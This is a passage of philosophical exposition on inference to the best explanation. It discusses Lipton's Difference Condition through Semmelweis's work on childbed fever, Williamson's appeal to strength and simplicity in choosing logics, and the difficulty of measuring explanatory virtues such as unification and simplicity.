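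The priest and the delivery position did differ between the clinics, so Semmelweis removed the differences. The priest agreed to take another route, and women in the students' clinic began to give birth on their sides, as women in the other clinic did. Semmelweis wrote that he tried the new position like a drowning man grasping at a straw. Neither change reduced the deaths.

In March 1847 Semmelweis's colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student's knife accidentally pricked his finger during an autopsy. The post-mortem findings matched those in women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that particles from corpses had killed Kolletschka, and that doctors and students were carrying the same particles from the autopsy room to their patients. Midwives had much less contact with corpses. In mid-May he made everyone in the students' clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution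 before examining patients. In May, 36 of 294 women died (12.2 per cent). From June to December, 56 of 1,841 died (3.0 per cent).

The hypothesis therefore met the Difference Condition for two contrasts, between the two clinics and between the months before and after the washing. It also fitted other contrasts. Women who gave birth in the street on the way to hospital, and so were not examined by students during labour, almost never fell ill. Before 1840, both clinics trained students and midwives, and doctors who had worked in the midwives' clinic then remembered no significant difference in deaths between the two.

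### Rappaport's objection: isn't this just Mill?

Lipton modelled the Difference Condition on Mill's method of difference. Mill's statement of the method, published in 1843, requires the case with the effect and the case without it to be alike in every circumstance but one. In 1996 the philosopher Steven Rappaport asked whether inference to the best explanation differed from Mill's methods at all. If Semmelweis just changed one thing and watched what happened, it is hard to see what explanatory loveliness added.

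Scholl (2014), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in the Catch-22*, sets out Lipton's two answers. The first is that no two real cases differ in only one respect, so Mill's method alone can't pick out the difference that matters. Lipton thinks we pick the one that would give the loveliest explanation, for example because it specifies a mechanism or unifies many facts. The second is that Mill's method can't establish that an unobserved difference exists. Semmelweis never saw particles from a corpse enter a patient. According to Lipton, he inferred that they did because this would explain the contrast so well.

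Rappaport thought that Mill could deal with both problems. To narrow down the differences, we can ignore any circumstance that has occurred before without the effect. If someone starts singing just as the wind gets up and the leaves move, we can ignore the singing, because people have often sung while the leaves kept still. Scholl rejects this principle because most causes produce their effects only when other conditions are in place. The switch on his coffee machine is a cause of coffee, even though he gets none when the water tank is empty.

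For unobserved differences, Rappaport turned to another of Mill's methods, which subtracts the effects of known causes and attributes what remains to a further cause, as in the discovery of Neptune. Scholl replies that astronomers already knew how a planet would disturb Uranus's orbit and only had to work out where the planet was, whereas Semmelweis didn't yet know that matter from corpses could cause childbed fever.

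Scholl offers a better defence of Mill. We don't need to know the other possible causes, as long as we know how often the effect occurs without the suspected cause. If the light in your room hardly ever comes on by itself, and comes on when you flip the switch, you can conclude that the switch works even if you don't know how many other switches in the house control it.

One can try this on Semmelweis's figures, which Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, have checked and corrected. From June 1847 to February 1849, while the students' clinic was using chlorine, 122 women died there out of 6,189. Suppose that whatever killed them had been the only cause at work from July 1840 to October 1846, when the clinic admitted 18,793 women. One would then expect about

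$$18{,}793 \times \frac{122}{6{,}189} \approx 370$$

deaths. In fact there were 2,117, so something else must have been killing women in those years, and the calculation makes no mention of loveliness.

It does assume that the other causes of death were about equally common in both periods. A Copenhagen professor named Levy questioned this assumption at the time, pointing out that childbed fever rises and falls by itself and that seven good months might be luck. Semmelweis answered in his book that the evidence now covered twelve years rather than seven months.

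The calculation also can't distinguish between things that the washing removed together. We now know that bacteria cause childbed fever, and that matter from a corpse would be harmless if it were sterile. Scholl argues that explanatory reasoning does worse than Mill's method here, because it would have justified Semmelweis in believing that the matter itself was the cause. This is a good objection to the view that loveliness is a reliable guide. It is a weaker objection to Lipton's description of how people reason, since Semmelweis did draw that more specific conclusion.

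As for the unobserved particles, Scholl points out that Semmelweis could smell them. Hands washed with ordinary soap still smelled of corpses, and he took this as proof that some matter remained. This weakens Lipton's example, but the smell showed only what was on the doctors' hands, and Semmelweis still had to infer that it entered the patients' blood. Scholl (2012), in *Causal inference, mechanisms, and the Semmelweis case*, says that Semmelweis used animal experiments to close this gap, so a follower of Mill can appeal to those experiments even here. On the whole, Rappaport's objection seems to succeed for the conclusion that the washing saved lives, though Lipton has a better case for the conclusion about particles from corpses.

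### What the Difference Condition leaves open

We can apply the condition only after choosing a foil. Bird distinguishes between asking why the students' clinic had more childbed fever than the midwives' clinic and asking why anyone gets it. Semmelweis's evidence mostly concerned the difference between the clinics, but he wanted to explain every case. Suppose we ask instead why women died more often in the midwives' clinic than at home. Bird puts the death rates at over 3 per cent in the clinic and about 0.5 per cent at home. The midwives didn't take part in autopsies, so particles from autopsies don't seem to explain this contrast. Semmelweis attributed the deaths in the midwives' clinic to decaying matter inside the patients' own bodies, but then women who gave birth at home should have infected themselves about as often.

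So the same hypothesis does well with one foil and badly with another. If a hypothesis had to explain every known contrast, there would be no need to choose a foil, but then Semmelweis should have given up a hypothesis that was largely on the right track.

Using a contrast also requires deciding what counts as a counterpart, which Lipton lists among the questions he hasn't answered. In one example, Lewis went to Monash University in 1979 rather than to Oxford because Monash had invited him. This is a good explanation if Oxford hadn't invited him, whether or not Cambridge had. Lipton says that it is usually clear in practice which absence is relevant, but that he would like a principled account.

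The case of crowding is less clear. The two clinics took turns admitting patients, usually for a day at a time, but every weekend the students' clinic admitted them for 48 hours without a break. "Crowding" has a counterpart in the midwives' clinic, but "a two-day rush of admissions" doesn't, so the suspected cause passes the test if we describe it the second way. Semmelweis had other evidence against crowding. Scholl shows that he measured it by the number of births each month. In 24 of 76 months, the students' clinic had fewer births than in its busiest month, January 1846, but a higher death rate. Monthly totals are good evidence against crowding in general, though they can't show whether the weekends mattered.

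A formal model can settle what counts as a counterpart. In *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), the computer scientist Tim Miller uses structural causal models to build a definition on Lipton's condition. These models consist of variables and equations that state how each variable depends on the others. Miller treats questions about one case separately from questions about two actual cases, so his definition covers both the thermometer and Smith and Jones. With such a model, we can check for a counterpart by seeing whether a variable takes the same value in both cases. But we have to choose the variables first, and "crowding" and "weekend rush" would be different variables.

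Several differences may also pass the test at once. The priest, the delivery position, the autopsies and the sex of the trainees all did, since the students were men and the midwives women. Semmelweis could test some of these by removing them, but he couldn't test everything, and an accident to a colleague made him think of the autopsies. Lipton leaves open what we should say when several differences contribute to an effect, or when some work against each other.

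### Bird: eliminating the rivals

Bird found it odd that Lipton never says what made the winning hypothesis lovelier than the others, even though the childbed fever case is the most detailed case study in his book. Bird thinks this is because loveliness played no part. Semmelweis rejected the priest hypothesis because the women kept dying after he moved the priest, which showed that it was false, and not because he found it less lovely than the hypothesis about infected hands.

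Bird calls this "Holmesian inference", after Sherlock Holmes's remark that when you have eliminated the impossible, whatever remains must be the truth. It has three premises:

1. The fact has an explanation.
2. Only hypotheses h₁, …, hₙ could explain it.
3. The evidence shows that all of them except hₙ are false.

It follows that hₙ explains the fact. This is a deduction, so nobody has to weigh one virtue against another.

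It is hard to know whether the list of alternatives is complete. UC Irvine's *The Nature and Limits of Eliminative Reasoning* (2026), the abstract of a talk, describes a familiar worry that elimination only moves the problem to this list, and notes that unforeseen alternatives have undone influential eliminative arguments. Bird replies that we don't have to rule out every conceivable hypothesis, only those that could easily have been true. He admits that Semmelweis's first list left out some of these, but thinks the hand-washing made up for it because it was an experiment of the kind Mill described. Even so, he thinks it established only that something washed off the students' hands had caused the extra deaths. This sounds right, but people can disagree about which hypotheses could easily have been true, and Bird gives no rule for deciding.

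The philosopher Alex Broadbent defended Lipton by denying that Semmelweis had refuted the priest hypothesis. Perhaps the effects of religion are delayed, or perhaps the priest's sudden absence alarmed the patients as much as his presence had. Broadbent says such hypotheses fit the evidence but are "incredibly unlovely". They do fit the evidence, but they are also incredibly improbable, so the example doesn't show that we reject them for being unlovely.

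If Bird is right, Lipton loses his best example of scientists ranking hypotheses by loveliness, but he keeps the Difference Condition. Bird relies on it himself when he says that the weather and crowding couldn't explain the difference between the clinics.

### How well did Semmelweis reason?

Lipton and Bird both consider Semmelweis an excellent reasoner. In *Shattering the Myth of Semmelweis* (2013), Dana Tulodziecki argues that he wasn't, and that it is therefore not puzzling that other doctors rejected his views for so long.

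Some of the evidence supports her. Besides his trouble with home births, Semmelweis changed his hypothesis to fit new outbreaks. In October 1847, examiners went from a patient with cancer of the womb to twelve women in labour, washing only with soap in between, and eleven of the twelve died. He concluded that matter from living patients could also cause the fever. In November, many patients died in a room they shared with a woman who had a diseased knee, and he concluded that the air could also carry such matter. These were reasonable guesses, but each made the hypothesis harder to refute. In the English translation, Semmelweis also says that deaths in his clinic in the last seven months of 1847 fell below those in the midwives' clinic. But his own figures are 3.0 per cent for his clinic in those months and about 1 per cent for the midwives' clinic over the whole year.

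The clinics were also not similar enough for a clean comparison. Stang and colleagues point out that healthier women were probably better able to avoid the students' clinic, so its patients may have been in worse health when they arrived. During bad outbreaks that clinic also sent large numbers of sick women to other wards, where their deaths didn't count towards its death rate, and this would have made the difference between the clinics look smaller than it was. But for transfers to explain the whole fall in the death rate from 1846 to 1848, they would have had to hide about 360 deaths in 1848, eight times the number recorded that year. Stang and colleagues think this unrealistic.

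They also found that the death rate in the students' clinic had fallen to 4.9 per cent between November 1846 and March 1847, before anyone washed in chlorine. Semmelweis's explanation was that another assistant, Dr Breit, was in charge during those months, and he and his students rarely carried out autopsies. The rate rose to 18.3 per cent in April, when Semmelweis, who did autopsies regularly, came back. On this account the fall supports his hypothesis, but the change of assistant may have changed other things in the clinic.

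If Tulodziecki is right, the case is a poor model of how scientists ought to reason, though it may still describe how one scientist reasoned. Lipton would then also have to describe how the doubters reasoned. Levy wanted monthly figures for earlier years before he would credit the results. He may have set a higher standard than Semmelweis for when an explanation is good enough to infer, and the Difference Condition doesn't determine whose standard was right.

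## Williamson's account: weighing strength against simplicity without a formula

Most of Lipton's examples are searches for a cause, such as Semmelweis's search for what was killing his patients. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher and logician at Oxford, also uses inference to the best explanation for questions that have no cause to find, such as which laws of logic are true. He thinks philosophers should choose between theories much as physicists do, by comparing how simple and informative they are and how well they fit what we already know. According to PhilEvents' *Williamson on Abductive Philosophy* (2017), the notice for a workshop in Vienna, his paper "Abductive Philosophy" (2016) argues that philosophers already use this method to some extent, and should use it more, and more systematically.

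Williamson (2019), in *Armchair Philosophy*, defends the method by pointing to mathematics. Mathematicians do no experiments, but they don't rely on proof alone, because every proof starts from principles that they accept without proof. Bertrand Russell said in a 1907 paper that we believe these principles because we can see that their consequences are true. For example, most people are surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than they are of any axiom of set theory from which a mathematician might derive it. Russell called this induction. Williamson prefers "abduction", because generalising from examples never introduces new terms, and the axioms usually do. He also accepts the name "inference to the best explanation", and cites Lipton's book, but he adds that explanations in mathematics unify many seemingly unrelated facts by deriving them from a few general principles, rather than by giving causes.

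### Logical strength and scientific strength

Williamson (2022), in *Is Logic about Validity?*, says that we want theories with the best combination of strength and simplicity. He uses "strength" to mean informativeness and "simplicity" to mean the absence of gerrymandering, so a theory that has been patched case by case to get the right answers isn't simple.

Logicians have an exact definition of one kind of strength. Theory T₁ is logically stronger than theory T₂ if everything that follows from T₂ also follows from T₁, but not the other way round. Like the ranking by Lipton's virtues, this is only a partial ordering, and Williamson uses an example from physics to show how much it leaves out. Suppose one person accepts Einstein's special theory of relativity (SR) and an opponent asserts only that it is wrong (¬SR). The first person has a full and exact account of motion at all times and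 places, while the opponent holds only that SR goes wrong somewhere, with no account of where, when or how. SR is far more informative, yet it isn't logically stronger, because ¬SR doesn't follow from it. Williamson therefore says that SR is *scientifically* stronger than ¬SR.

The opponent may even be right. According to general relativity, SR isn't exactly true where there is gravity, so if we read SR as a universal claim, ¬SR is true. Physicists still use SR all the time, and nobody could calculate anything from ¬SR.

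If one theory is logically stronger than another, it is also scientifically stronger. For other pairs of theories, Williamson gives no measure of scientific strength and relies on us to see which theory is more informative. This is easy with SR and ¬SR, but would be much harder with two good theories that answer different questions. He says strength looks more tractable than simplicity, but he can define only logical strength, and the relativity example shows that this isn't the kind of strength we want.

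Strength can't be the only criterion, because the strongest theory is a contradictory one. In classical logic, the standard textbook logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent theory answers every yes-or-no question with both yes and no. Williamson says the trouble with such a theory is that it conflicts with all our evidence, not its strength as such.

### Why we don't retreat to a safer theory

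Scientists prefer strong theories for some reason other than probability, since a logically stronger theory can never be more probable than a weaker one. Walker's detailed explanation of the sirens, for example, could be no more probable than the vague one.

Williamson gives other reasons for preferring strength. We want theories to answer our questions, and a stronger theory answers more of them. It also tends to explain and predict more, which gives it more chances to win support from the evidence. But once a theory has won that support, we could always make ourselves safer by weakening it. Suppose the evidence leaves T₁ with a probability of 60 per cent and an incompatible rival, T₂, with 30 per cent. Then

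$$P(T_1 \lor T_2) = 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.$$

If we cared only about being right, we would replace our belief in T₁ with a belief in "T₁ or T₂". We could then add a third theory, and a fourth, until we believed only something like "T₁ or not T₁", which is certain but doesn't answer any question we had. According to Williamson, we avoid weakening our beliefs in this way because we would lose answers.

This explains why we want a strong theory, but wanting an answer isn't evidence that it is true. Williamson adds that scientists usually compare rivals of similar scientific strength. If so, strength makes little difference to most of their choices, which must depend on fit and simplicity instead. In his own disputes in logic, however, he often objects that the rival theory is too weak.

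### The missing definition of "simpler"

Fit and strength together don't rule out enough theories. A theory could agree with SR everywhere except in one unexplored cave on Mars, where it predicts speeds twice as high as SR does. It would fit all our evidence, since nobody has been to the cave, and it would be as informative as SR, since it gives an exact answer for every place. The theory is silly, but we can't say why without appealing to something like simplicity.

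Williamson accepts that he can't fully say what simplicity is, and calls a robust definition of "simpler" "elusive". But he says that without some criterion of simplicity, it is hard to explain what is wrong with even the most outrageously ad hoc hypotheses. He doesn't say that no definition exists, or that we could do without one.

In practice, people reject silly theories without a definition. In *Reply to Sider*, Williamson says that chemists, archaeologists and detectives all need inference to the best explanation to dismiss the endless complicated alternatives that a clever person could invent but "good sense would not take seriously". One of his examples is a detective investigating what seems to be a local gang killing. An elaborate conspiracy of international Freemasons would explain the same evidence without violating any law of physics, but the detective ranks it lower. In Lipton's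 account, background beliefs keep such hypotheses off the short list, and Williamson's "good sense" has a similar role.

Williamson doesn't say how to trade the virtues against each other either. He remarks that a little more strength may not justify a lot more complexity, but he doesn't say how much complexity would be too much. In later work he warns that philosophers who complicate a theory to save all the apparent data risk overfitting, which means tailoring the theory to errors in the data. An interpreter could fairly call this an "informal method", though Williamson doesn't use that phrase in *Is Logic about Validity?* or in his reply to Sider.

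### Excluded middle

The law of excluded middle is that, for any claim, either it or its negation holds:

$$\forall P\,(P \lor \neg P).$$

The law sounds obvious, but philosophers have proposed many exceptions. Perhaps it is neither true nor false today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, or that a man with thinning hair is bald. Williamson thinks all these exceptions are mistaken, but not that they are all trivially mistaken. He therefore wants to compare the consequences of accepting the law with those of rejecting it in various ways.

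The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer rejected the law of excluded middle because he thought that mathematical objects are mental constructions, so a mathematical statement is true only if we can prove it. His followers, the intuitionists, argue that nobody could prove the law in general, since the proof would give us a procedure for answering every yes-or-no question. They conclude that the general law is false, though they can't consistently deny any particular instance of it.

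When the logics contain only words like "not", "and" and "or", classical logic is logically stronger than intuitionistic logic, because every intuitionist theorem is a classical theorem but not vice versa. Once we add the quantifier "for every P", classical logicians can assert the general law and intuitionists can assert its negation. Each logic then has a theorem that the other lacks, so neither is logically stronger. Williamson compares this with SR and ¬SR. The general law is much more informative than its bare negation, and people who accept it can prove more.

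A well-known proof illustrates this. Can an irrational number raised to an irrational power be rational? By excluded middle, the number √2 raised to the power √2 is either rational or not. If it is rational, the answer is yes. If it isn't, raise it to the power √2 again:

$$\left(\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}\right)^{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}^{\,2} = 2,$$

so the answer is still yes. Intuitionists can't accept this proof, because it doesn't determine which of the two cases holds. They can answer this particular question in another way, but some standard theorems of mathematics have no intuitionist proof at all.

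Since every science needs some logic to draw conclusions from its theories, a weak logic makes the other sciences weaker too. Williamson's extreme example is a logic in which nothing follows from a set of premises except the premises themselves, so a physicist who used it could never derive a prediction.

Williamson (2017), in *Semantic Paradoxes and Abductive Methodology*, argues that revising classical logic has much worse consequences than its critics usually recognise. The critics are responding to serious paradoxes, such as the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is true, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is. Some logicians avoid the contradiction by giving up excluded middle, and say that they can keep the law for mathematics, where there are no such sentences. Williamson replies that scientists apply mathematics to the rest of the world, where the critics' reasons for giving up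 the law often still hold. For example, someone who gives it up because of vague words may keep it for numbers, but economists apply numbers to vague things like markets.

### Beall: is this just conservatism?

The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine had argued against nonclassical logics on the ground that we should change our existing theories as little as possible. Williamson's argument doesn't officially use this premise, but Beall, in *On Williamson's new Quinean argument against nonclassical logic*, argues that it relies on it. Beall defends a logic weaker than classical logic. He thinks the paradoxes are strange phenomena of the kind that force people in every field to accept surprising theories.

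Williamson can answer that weakness is a fault whichever theory came first. If everyone had always used intuitionist logic, someone proposing classical logic could still point out how much more it lets us prove. This seems right about strength but is less convincing about his other criterion, fit with what we already know. We count a great deal of mathematics as known because people proved it with classical logic, so a rival that can't reproduce those results appears to fit our knowledge badly. On this criterion, classical logic does have an advantage from having come first.

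### Russell and Priest: is a stronger logic a better one?

In *Deviance and vice*, the philosopher Gillian Russell (2019) argues that logical strength is neither a virtue nor a vice, that it doesn't entail scientific strength, and that many modern logics are equal in scientific strength or could be made equal. She treats a logic as a theory of which arguments are valid. A weak logic classifies every argument as valid or invalid, just as a strong one does, so in this respect it is no less informative.

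She grants that there is still a difference, since if you learn that a form of argument is valid, you know that no argument of that form will take you from truths to a falsehood, whereas learning that it is invalid doesn't tell you which arguments of that form fail. But she thinks supporters of a weaker logic could make up the difference by adding this information.

Williamson replies that Russell has confused a logic with a description of it. We can describe the physicist's useless logic completely in one sentence, but the logic is still useless. He also argues that nobody could supply the missing information. The invalid form "B, therefore A" fails whenever B is true and A is false, so listing all its failures would require knowing whether every sentence in the language is true or false. Believers in ¬SR could just as well promise a complete list of the places where SR goes wrong. Williamson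 says that we have to compare the theories actually available, and that such a list, even if somebody produced it, would make the theory hugely complicated.

This is a good reply if logic is about the world, as Williamson believes. On his view, a sentence is a logical truth if generalising over all its non-logical words produces a true generalisation. "It is raining or it isn't" is a logical truth because "P or not P" is true for every P. One odd result is that "There are at least two things" is a logical truth, because it is true and has no non-logical words to generalise over. Williamson accepts this. Blake-Turner (2020) asks what the truth of a generalisation has to do with logical truth, and thinks that the best available answer, stipulating that they go together, changes the subject without good reason. So people have to agree on what a logic is a theory of before they can weigh the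 strength of two logics.

Graham Priest, a philosopher who thinks that some contradictions are true, agrees with Williamson that we should choose a logic by inference to the best explanation. But Priest (2024), in *Reflections on Williamson on Logic and Validity*, denies that classical logic wins on strength. He says that making more arguments valid doesn't make a logic better, just as implying that there are more species doesn't make a theory of evolution better. Some of the extra arguments that classical logic makes valid look bad. In classical logic, if A is false, then "if A, then B" is true for any B. Since Melbourne isn't in the Northern Hemisphere, it would follow that if it is in the Northern Hemisphere, then pigs fly.

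Priest also points out that some logics, the best known being Aristotle's, have theorems that classical logic lacks. Aristotle inferred from "All As are Bs" and "All As are Cs" that some Bs are Cs. This doesn't follow in classical logic, because there might be no As. Neither logic is logically stronger than the other, so the textbook definition can't settle which is better.

Priest's preferred logic, LP, doesn't allow us to infer everything from a contradiction. But he says its users can reason classically whenever they like by assuming that their subject matter is consistent. They can therefore reason about every situation that a classical logician can, and about inconsistent ones as well. He concludes that LP is in this sense the *stronger* logic.

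Williamson would probably not call this strength, because he defines strength as informativeness, and a theory that allows for more situations usually gives us less information about the one we are in. He had already objected to similar proposals for adding assumptions, arguing that they fail when scientists apply mathematics, though Priest doubts that the objection applies to him. Priest adds that for a long time the most successful applied mathematics wasn't classical. Until the nineteenth century, people who used calculus relied on infinitely small quantities, which they treated in contradictory ways.

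### Wittgenstein's possible children

Williamson also uses the method to defend a surprising thesis called necessitism, that necessarily everything is necessarily something:

$$\Box\forall x\,\Box\exists y\; x = y.$$

The box means "necessarily". Roughly, everything that exists had to exist, and nothing else could have existed. Sider (2016), in *On Williamson and Simplicity in Modal Logic*, gives the example of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had no children but could have had some. If Williamson is right, there is something that could have been Wittgenstein's child, though it isn't a person and has no mass or location. On this view, the same things would have existed whatever had happened, but different ones could have been concrete.

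Williamson argues that this follows from the best logic of necessity and possibility. A short proof illustrates the argument. Let *t* be any person.

1. *t* is identical to *t*.
2. So there is something identical to *t*.
3. Whatever we can prove by logic alone is necessary, so necessarily there is something identical to *t*.

If you think that people might never have existed, you have to restrict one of these steps, and Williamson argues that every restriction makes the logic more complicated or too weak. His main argument concerns properties. He wants a principle that guarantees a property for every condition we can state, including the condition of being Sider. According to Williamson, his opponents can't adequately explain what would have tied that property to Sider rather than to someone else if Sider had never existed, and if they weaken the principle to avoid the question, it becomes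 too weak for mathematics.

Bricker (2014), in *Methodology of Modal Logic as Metaphysics*, compares Williamson's approach with David Lewis's argument that other possible worlds are as real as ours. Lewis and Williamson both accept a strange view of what exists for its theoretical benefits, and both think that trained philosophers should assess those benefits, rather than lay people consulting their intuitions. Williamson differs in weighing the benefits and drawbacks of systems of logic directly.

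Sider grants that necessitist logic is simpler and stronger, but denies that this is a reason to believe it. He says simplicity counts only for certain concepts. "Everyone who says something false is lying" is a simple theory of lying, but it is wrong about innocent mistakes. Sider also uses Nelson Goodman's example of "grue". A thing is grue if someone examined it before a certain date and it was green, or if nobody did and it is blue. "All emeralds are grue" is just as short as "All emeralds are green", so if we favoured short generalisations in every vocabulary, we would have no guidance.

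Detectives appeal to simplicity even though their concepts aren't fundamental. According to Sider, this appeal derives from simplicity in physics, because a needlessly complicated crime would require a needlessly complicated physical world. He doubts that necessity has any such connection with physics. On his view, a necessary truth is just a truth of one of several assorted kinds on a more or less conventional list. He also thinks the concept of necessity lacks the record of use in successful theories that would show it to be fundamental.

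Williamson answers that the Freemasons' conspiracy, described in terms of physics, needn't be any more complicated than a gang killing. If we could define "gang killing" in those terms at all, he adds, the definition would be an endless list of arrangements of particles with nothing physical in common. If lacking a common physical feature disqualifies a concept, it disqualifies the concepts of criminology as much as those of the logic of necessity.

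He also argues that physics is already about possibility. Physicists describe a system by its phase space, the set of all the states it could be in. For *n* particles, each state is a list of 6*n* numbers, six for each particle. No single history of the system passes through every state, so physicists have to reason about states that never occur. Sider allows appeals to simplicity in physics, and Williamson thinks Sider should therefore allow them for *physical* necessity, where they favour necessitism as before. It was physically possible for Wittgenstein to have a child, so anyone who accepts necessitism about physical possibility already has to accept the strange non-concrete children, and gains little by resisting the rest of necessitism.

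Sider thinks we should also try to limit the number of things we believe exist. Williamson agrees only where this makes a theory simpler or stronger. He notes that set theorists tend to favour axioms that give them more sets, because the resulting theory is more unified.

Williamson seems to have the stronger argument about detectives, but Sider's example of lying still needs an answer. Some concepts are plainly bad for building simple laws. Sider admits that he can't say in general which ones, and Williamson doesn't provide a test either. Even with an exact measure of simplicity, we would still need to decide which vocabulary to apply it in.

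### One method, two logics

Williamson and Priest both think that there is one correct logic and that we should find it by inference to the best explanation. Williamson concludes that it is classical logic, and Priest that it is a logic in which contradictions can be true. Since the same method leads them to opposite conclusions, one might object that it supports neither.

Williamson isn't surprised by such disagreements, since physicists who all use the method have deep disagreements too. He thinks that philosophers who treat logic as a theory of valid arguments overlook how weak their favourite logics are, and that this may be why some of them prefer those logics. In the talk abstract *Must Do "Must Do Better" Better*, by contrast, Restall (2025) thinks that Williamson's own unusual view of logic and semantics helps explain how he reached necessitism, and that a more orthodox view would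 undercut the argument.

The disagreement is poor evidence that no rule governs the weighing. Priest has proposed scoring logics on several virtues and adding up the weighted scores, and as far as he knows, Williamson doesn't object to this method. Two people could use the same scoring rule and still get different results if they disagreed about what a logic is a theory of, what counts as data, or what counts as strength. Williamson and Priest disagree about at least the last of these. Similarly, people who apply Bayes' theorem to different starting probabilities can reach different conclusions.

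The disagreement does count against the more optimistic view that philosophers can settle their disputes by doing what scientists do. *Disentangling scientific realism from anti-exceptionalism* (2025) points out that if we choose logics as scientists choose theories, we still have to ask how scientists choose theories. The usual answer is a list of virtues, and the lists vary. *Logical Abductivism* mentions unifying and explanatory power, not being ad hoc, fruitfulness, strength and simplicity, but leaves the list open with an "etc."

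### Williamson and Lipton

Lipton mostly discusses explanations of particular facts, such as why more women died in one clinic than in the other. Williamson mostly compares whole theories and asks how much each would explain overall. As a result, he has little use for the parts of Lipton's account that depend on causes. To apply the Difference Condition, we look for a case where the effect didn't occur, but if excluded middle is true, it never fails, so we have no such case to compare with the others.

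For Lipton, an explanation is lovely to the extent that it provides understanding, but understanding matters less to Williamson. He says that good generalisations are illuminating, but his official criteria are strength and simplicity, and he explains a theory's strength in terms of how many of our questions it answers. So, unlike Lipton, he doesn't have to say what understanding is. Lipton also hopes that lovelier explanations will generally be likelier, whereas Williamson says that strength tends to make a theory *less* probable, but still values it.

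Lipton mainly wanted to describe how people reason, while Williamson recommends a method to philosophers, many of whom don't consciously use it. A recommendation is harder to follow if its main terms are undefined.

Williamson and Lipton are closest on subjects where Williamson doesn't expect to find general laws, such as ethics, the theory of knowledge and much of biology. For these he recommends building simplified models instead. One of his examples is why species tend to reproduce with two sexes rather than three. Biologists can invent rules for reproduction with three sexes, work out what would happen over many generations, and see what goes wrong. Perhaps the species would have too little variety to survive a change in its environment. As in Lipton, the question contrasts a fact with a foil, and the answer would be causal.

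## Why simplicity and the other virtues have no agreed measure

Williamson doesn't define "simpler", and Lipton lists the virtues of a lovely explanation without saying how to measure them. Statisticians, computer scientists and other philosophers have tried to measure these virtues, and have made more progress with simplicity than with scope, precision, mechanism or unification.

### Scope, precision and mechanism

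If one theory explains everything that another does and more, it has more scope. In other cases we would have to count phenomena, and there is no standard way to do that. Newton's theory of gravitation explains the tides, which we could count as one phenomenon, as two (the daily rise and fall, and the higher tides at new and full moon), or as thousands, one for each harbour. Counting would also favour silly theories, such as the conjunction of Newton's theory and the germ theory of disease. This conjunction explains more than either theory does alone, but it explains the tides no better than Newton's theory does.

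An explanation is precise if it allows only a narrow range of outcomes. Suppose that, according to one theory, the light from some source has a wavelength between 400 and 500 nanometres, and according to a rival, between 600 and 720. The rival is less precise in terms of wavelength because it allows the wider range. But physicists also describe light by its frequency, and in those terms the first theory is less precise, because it allows a range of about 150 terahertz and the rival only about 83. We can be sure which theory is more precise only when one range lies inside the other.

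An explanation specifies a mechanism if it gives the steps by which the cause produces the effect. Semmelweis gave some of these steps when he said that particles from a corpse stuck to a doctor's hand and then entered a patient's blood. A microbiologist could add bacteria, toxins and the immune response, and a chemist could go further. More steps give more information, but at some point they stop helping us understand why the women died, and nobody has a general account of where that point is. Lipton's point that standards vary applies here too. Roche (2018), in *The Perils of Parsimony*, quotes his example that at some stages of science, no appeal to action at a distance could count as an adequate explanation, however well it fitted the evidence.

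### Unification: counting facts and counting arguments

A theory unifies phenomena if it shows that apparently separate things have the same explanation. In 1974 the philosopher Michael Friedman proposed, in effect, to measure this by counting the facts that we have to accept without explanation. Physicists once had to accept three such facts about gases: that they roughly obey the Boyle–Charles law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature; that they obey Graham's law, which concerns how fast they diffuse; and that they have the particular heat capacities they do. The kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a crowd of moving molecules, replaced all three with the single fact that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. The same laws explain the motions of planets and falling bodies, which reduces the number of unexplained facts further.

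But we could also reduce three facts to one by writing the three gas laws as a single sentence. To exclude this trick, Friedman counted a law as one only if we couldn't divide it into parts that we might have separate grounds for accepting. Philip Kitcher objected in 1976 that, on this definition, only indivisible laws can explain anything, whereas physicists usually derive a result from several laws together. Roche reports that he and Elliott Sober later modified Friedman's theory to escape this objection, but they think it fails for other reasons.

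Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument. A pattern is an argument with blanks and instructions for filling them. A Darwinian pattern might run: "Organisms with trait ___ left more offspring than those without it; offspring inherit the trait; so the trait became more common." Biologists can fill the blank with camouflage, sharp teeth or thick fur. On Kitcher's account, science unifies our beliefs by deriving as many of them as possible from as few patterns as possible.

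On this test alone, nothing could beat the pattern "God willed that ___; whatever God wills happens; therefore ___", because it yields any conclusion we like. Kitcher therefore required patterns to be stringent, meaning that they restrict what can go in the blanks. This rules out the divine pattern, but we now have to compare theories by how many conclusions they yield, how many patterns they use and how stringent each pattern is. Kitcher gave no general way to weigh these against each other. It is also unclear how to count patterns, since someone could treat natural selection and sexual selection as two patterns or as one pattern with a longer set of instructions.

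Even when it is clear which theory unifies more, we may not know which is simpler. Sober (2026), in *Ockham's Razor*, gives an example from research on chimpanzees, which learn to reach for food in ways that an experimenter can't see or hear. Some psychologists think that chimpanzees form beliefs about what the experimenter sees, and use this one hypothesis to explain many experiments. Others think that chimpanzees only learn how experimenters behave, which is a simpler ability but requires a different explanation for each experiment. Both sides can therefore claim that their view is simpler.

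### Four kinds of simplicity

A theory can be simpler than another because it posits fewer individual things, posits fewer kinds of thing, has fewer adjustable parameters (numbers that scientists set to fit the data), or takes fewer words or symbols to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* uses the discovery of Neptune to show that these kinds of simplicity can conflict. Positing Neptune added a planet, but it let astronomers leave the laws of motion and gravitation alone. Without the planet, they would have needed a more complicated law.

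Neptune was an extra thing but not an extra kind of thing, since astronomers already believed in planets. David Lewis thought only the number of kinds mattered. According to Brenner, in *Simplicity as a Criterion of Theory Choice in Metaphysics*, Lewis also admitted that his theory of possible worlds adds greatly to what we have to believe in. He thought this was worth accepting because the theory needs fewer basic concepts. Brenner asks how we could tell whether he was right about that.

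Counting kinds depends on how we divide things up. If a newly discovered particle is made of known constituents in a new arrangement, is it a new kind of thing? If so, is a new species of spider one too? Most people would want much more evidence for a new kind of matter than for a new spider, and a count of kinds would miss this difference even if we agreed on how to count.

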